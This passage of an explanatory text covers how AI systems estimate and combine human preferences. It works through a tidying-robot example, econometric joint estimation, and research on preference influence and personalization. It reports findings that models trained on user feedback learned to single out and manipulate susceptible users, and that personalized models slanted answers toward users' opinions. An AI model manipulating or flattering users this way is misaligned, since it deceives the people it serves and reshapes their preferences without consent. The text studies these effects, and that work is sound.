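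The model is theoretical and does not estimate how often people behave this way. It also assumes that a person's considered preference is the right one. That is plausible for crisps, but people answering survey questions calmly can underestimate how much a delay or a noise will bother them. If an owner calmly approves of loud runs but then stops every one, she may be learning that the noise bothers her more than she expected, and the robot should not dismiss her behaviour as an impulse.

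### When the robot changes what its owner wants

All the estimation methods described so far assume that a person's preferences exist independently of the system measuring them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, an AI system's actions can change a person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the person may value the same event differently in each state.

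One of their examples is a system that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He values the first theory at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the total of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

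Judging everything by a person's original preferences has problems too. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will try to keep him one, even if he later starts to change his mind. Derek, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and to remain one.

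Planning over a shorter period can remove some of a system's incentives to influence people, because the benefits of influence often come later. But it can also hide long-term harms. Clickbait, for example, scores best when a system optimizes only for the next click. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each rule either risks rewarding unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of them permits a policy only if it does at least as well as doing nothing under every preference the person might come to have. In several of their examples, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this standard.

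Part-worths create a further difficulty because choices reveal only differences between levels. Suppose the tidying robot can either leave the papers alone on a loud, slow run or move them on a quiet, fast one. If it moves them often enough, the owner may stop minding, and the part-worth of untouched papers may fall from 1.8 to 0.2. Whether the robot calculates that this change makes her better off depends on which level the designer set to zero.

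| Level set to zero | Value of the best run before | Value of the best run after |
|---|---|---|
| Papers moved | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Papers left untouched | 0 | 1.4 |

Both conventions predict the same choices, but a robot that adds up utility over several months would have a reason to change the owner's preferences only under the second. Choice data can't show which convention is correct, so the robot shouldn't compare utilities learned before and after her preferences change.

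Later experiments suggest that systems can learn to influence people without anyone intending it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A personalized system has more information for telling which users are susceptible.

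Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. They think AI assistants may be able to help people in acceptable ways without a theory of which preferences count when a person changes, as people already do for each other.

### Combining answers with behaviour

Survey answers and behaviour have different weaknesses, so econometricians often estimate one set of part-worths from both. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed this approach in transport research around 1990. Applied to the robot, it assumes that the same part-worths w lie behind the owner's answers and her behaviour at home, but that the two differ in scale. If w·x stands for the sum of an option's part-worths, the two choice probabilities are

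P_survey(A) = exp(w·x_A) / Σ exp(w·x_j)

P_home(A) = exp(λ w·x_A + c_A) / Σ exp(λ w·x_j + c_j)

where each sum covers all the options j in that choice. The survey's scale is fixed at 1, and λ is the scale at home relative to it. The constants c represent influences at home that have nothing to do with the attributes, such as habit or the effort of changing a default. The software then finds the values of w, λ and c that maximize

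Σ log P_survey(each answer) + Σ log P_home(each choice at home)

Suppose that at home every quiet run is slow and every loud run is fast. Neither is the default, and the owner picks the quiet run 55% of the time, which implies a utility difference of 0.2. Her behaviour can't show how much of this comes from noise and how much from duration, because the two always change together. The survey varied them separately and gave part-worths of 1.0 for quiet and 0.6 for fast. The survey difference between the same two runs is therefore 0.4, compared with 0.2 at home, so λ is 0.5. The robot can now predict a choice it has never seen her make, between a quiet, fast run and a loud, slow one. The utility difference at home would be 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, so she should pick the quiet, fast run 69% of the time.

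Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test of the shared-weights assumption in 1993. The researcher fits the two sources separately, then jointly, and checks how much worse the joint model fits. With three part-worths, separate fitting uses two more free parameters than joint fitting, so the researcher rejects shared weights at the 5% level if joint fitting lowers the log-likelihood by more than about 3.

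The assumption fails whenever something changes the ratios between part-worths. Hypothetical bias can change them, for example if the owner undervalues her time in the survey but not her peace and quiet. The assumption also fails if she answered the survey thoughtfully but acts on impulse, if her tastes have changed since the survey, or if her partner is the one who keeps stopping the robot.

A partial remedy is to estimate shared part-worths for noise and duration from the survey and behaviour data together, but a separate part-worth for papers from each. Suppose the part-worth for papers is 1.8 in the survey and 0.2 in her behaviour. She may have exaggerated in the survey, or she may have given up putting her papers back. A company forecasting sales can rely on behaviour because that is what it wants to predict. The robot has to decide which figure should guide its actions, and no statistical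 test can settle that. If it simply pools the data, 300 evenings of behaviour will outweigh a dozen survey answers, and if habit explains the behaviour, more evenings will make the robot more confident in the wrong figure.

Roboticists combine demonstrations and queries in much the same way, multiplying their likelihoods under one set of weights, as Bıyık and colleagues did with the Fetch arm. The main difference is that econometricians estimate the ratio between the two scales instead of fixing both in advance. The test for shared weights would also be useful in robotics. The students in Basu and colleagues' simulator often drove in one style and preferred to be driven in another, so a car that fitted one set of weights to both their driving and their preferences as passengers could end up with a compromise that matched neither.

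### What personalization can cost

Accurate knowledge of a user can make an assistant's answers worse. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with no personal information, with a profile of the user, with memories of past conversations, and with both. They measured whether the models brought up irrelevant personal details, left out options useful to the user, or slanted their answers toward the user's opinions. The table shows scores for four models, first without personal information and then with a profile. Higher scores are better.

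| Model | Avoiding irrelevant details | Including useful options | Resisting the user's opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 → 86 | 87 → 34 | 76 → 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 → 27 | 86 → 40 | 49 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 → 11 | 71 → 37 | 55 → 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 → 60 | 78 → 50 | 100 → 47 |

The first column partly reflects the design of the test, since a model without a profile has few personal details to mention. The evidence for slanted answers is stronger, because 94.8% of the responses switched sides when the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile. Profiles harmed the responses more than memories did on all three measures.

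Wang and colleagues then had five models consider whether the personal information was necessary before they answered. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had both a profile and memories, this raised its score for avoiding irrelevant details from 16 to 91. Its score for including useful options rose only from 31 to 39, compared with 83 without personal information. GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting the user's opinions rose from 20 to 48, compared with 99.5 without personal information. It is easier for a model to stop mentioning someone's job or health than to stop those facts from influencing what it recommends.

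These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the memories to make the models more likely to use them, and another language model scored the answers, although human annotators agreed with 84% to 90% of its judgements. People also want some of this slant. Someone asking which laptop to buy expects her preferences to count, but if she asks whether she was at fault in an argument, she may need to hear that she was.

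An assistant that personalized only its style would have less information it could use to flatter its user, because part-worths for brevity or formality don't include the user's opinions. But if it learned those part-worths from ratings, it could still learn that agreeing with the user earns higher ratings, as the trained models in PRISM-X apparently did. To prevent this, its designer would need to measure agreement as a separate attribute and leave it out of the reward.

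### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for an AI system, even one that can measure them perfectly, partly because preferences leave out the meaning of the values behind them. The tidying robot may have an estimate that untouched papers are worth 1.8 to its owner without having her reason. An owner who wants to keep her papers in order might welcome a robot that photographs the desk and puts everything back exactly. An owner whose papers are confidential would prefer the mess to the photograph, even though both owners could have made identical choices in every survey.

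They also argue that people may hold values that cannot be measured on a single scale. A conjoint model always implies a rate of exchange. If leaving the papers untouched has a part-worth of 1.8, saving 20 minutes has a part-worth of 0.6, and every minute counts equally, then saving an hour would make up for moving the papers. But the owner may think no amount of time saved could compensate for a breach of confidentiality, or she may have no settled view of how to compare the two. Expected utility theory also doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. An owner might want the robot to read her partner's letters, and estimating precisely how much she wants this would not make it right.

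One proposal is that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role instead of their owner's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. For example, a good cleaner doesn't read the letters on a desk, regardless of who is paying.

Someone who favours measuring preferences can accept much of this and still find part-worths useful. The robot could first rule out every run that breaks a limit its owner has endorsed, such as never photographing papers or never moving them without asking, and then use her part-worths to choose among the rest. An error in the weight for noise could then cause a loud evening but not a breach of her client's confidentiality. Role-based standards also leave many decisions open. For example, a code of conduct for cleaners doesn't specify how many extra minutes this owner would accept for a quieter run.

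If the owner writes the limits herself, they are stated preferences, and she may exaggerate them or forget the leaking window. Her partner, whose letters are also on the desk, should have a say too. She may also want to lift a limit just when it is meant to apply. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order some. When Alice first sets the rule, the assistant could ask how she wants to be able to change it. She might choose a one-day delay, so that a sudden craving couldn't override the rule but a real change of mind could.
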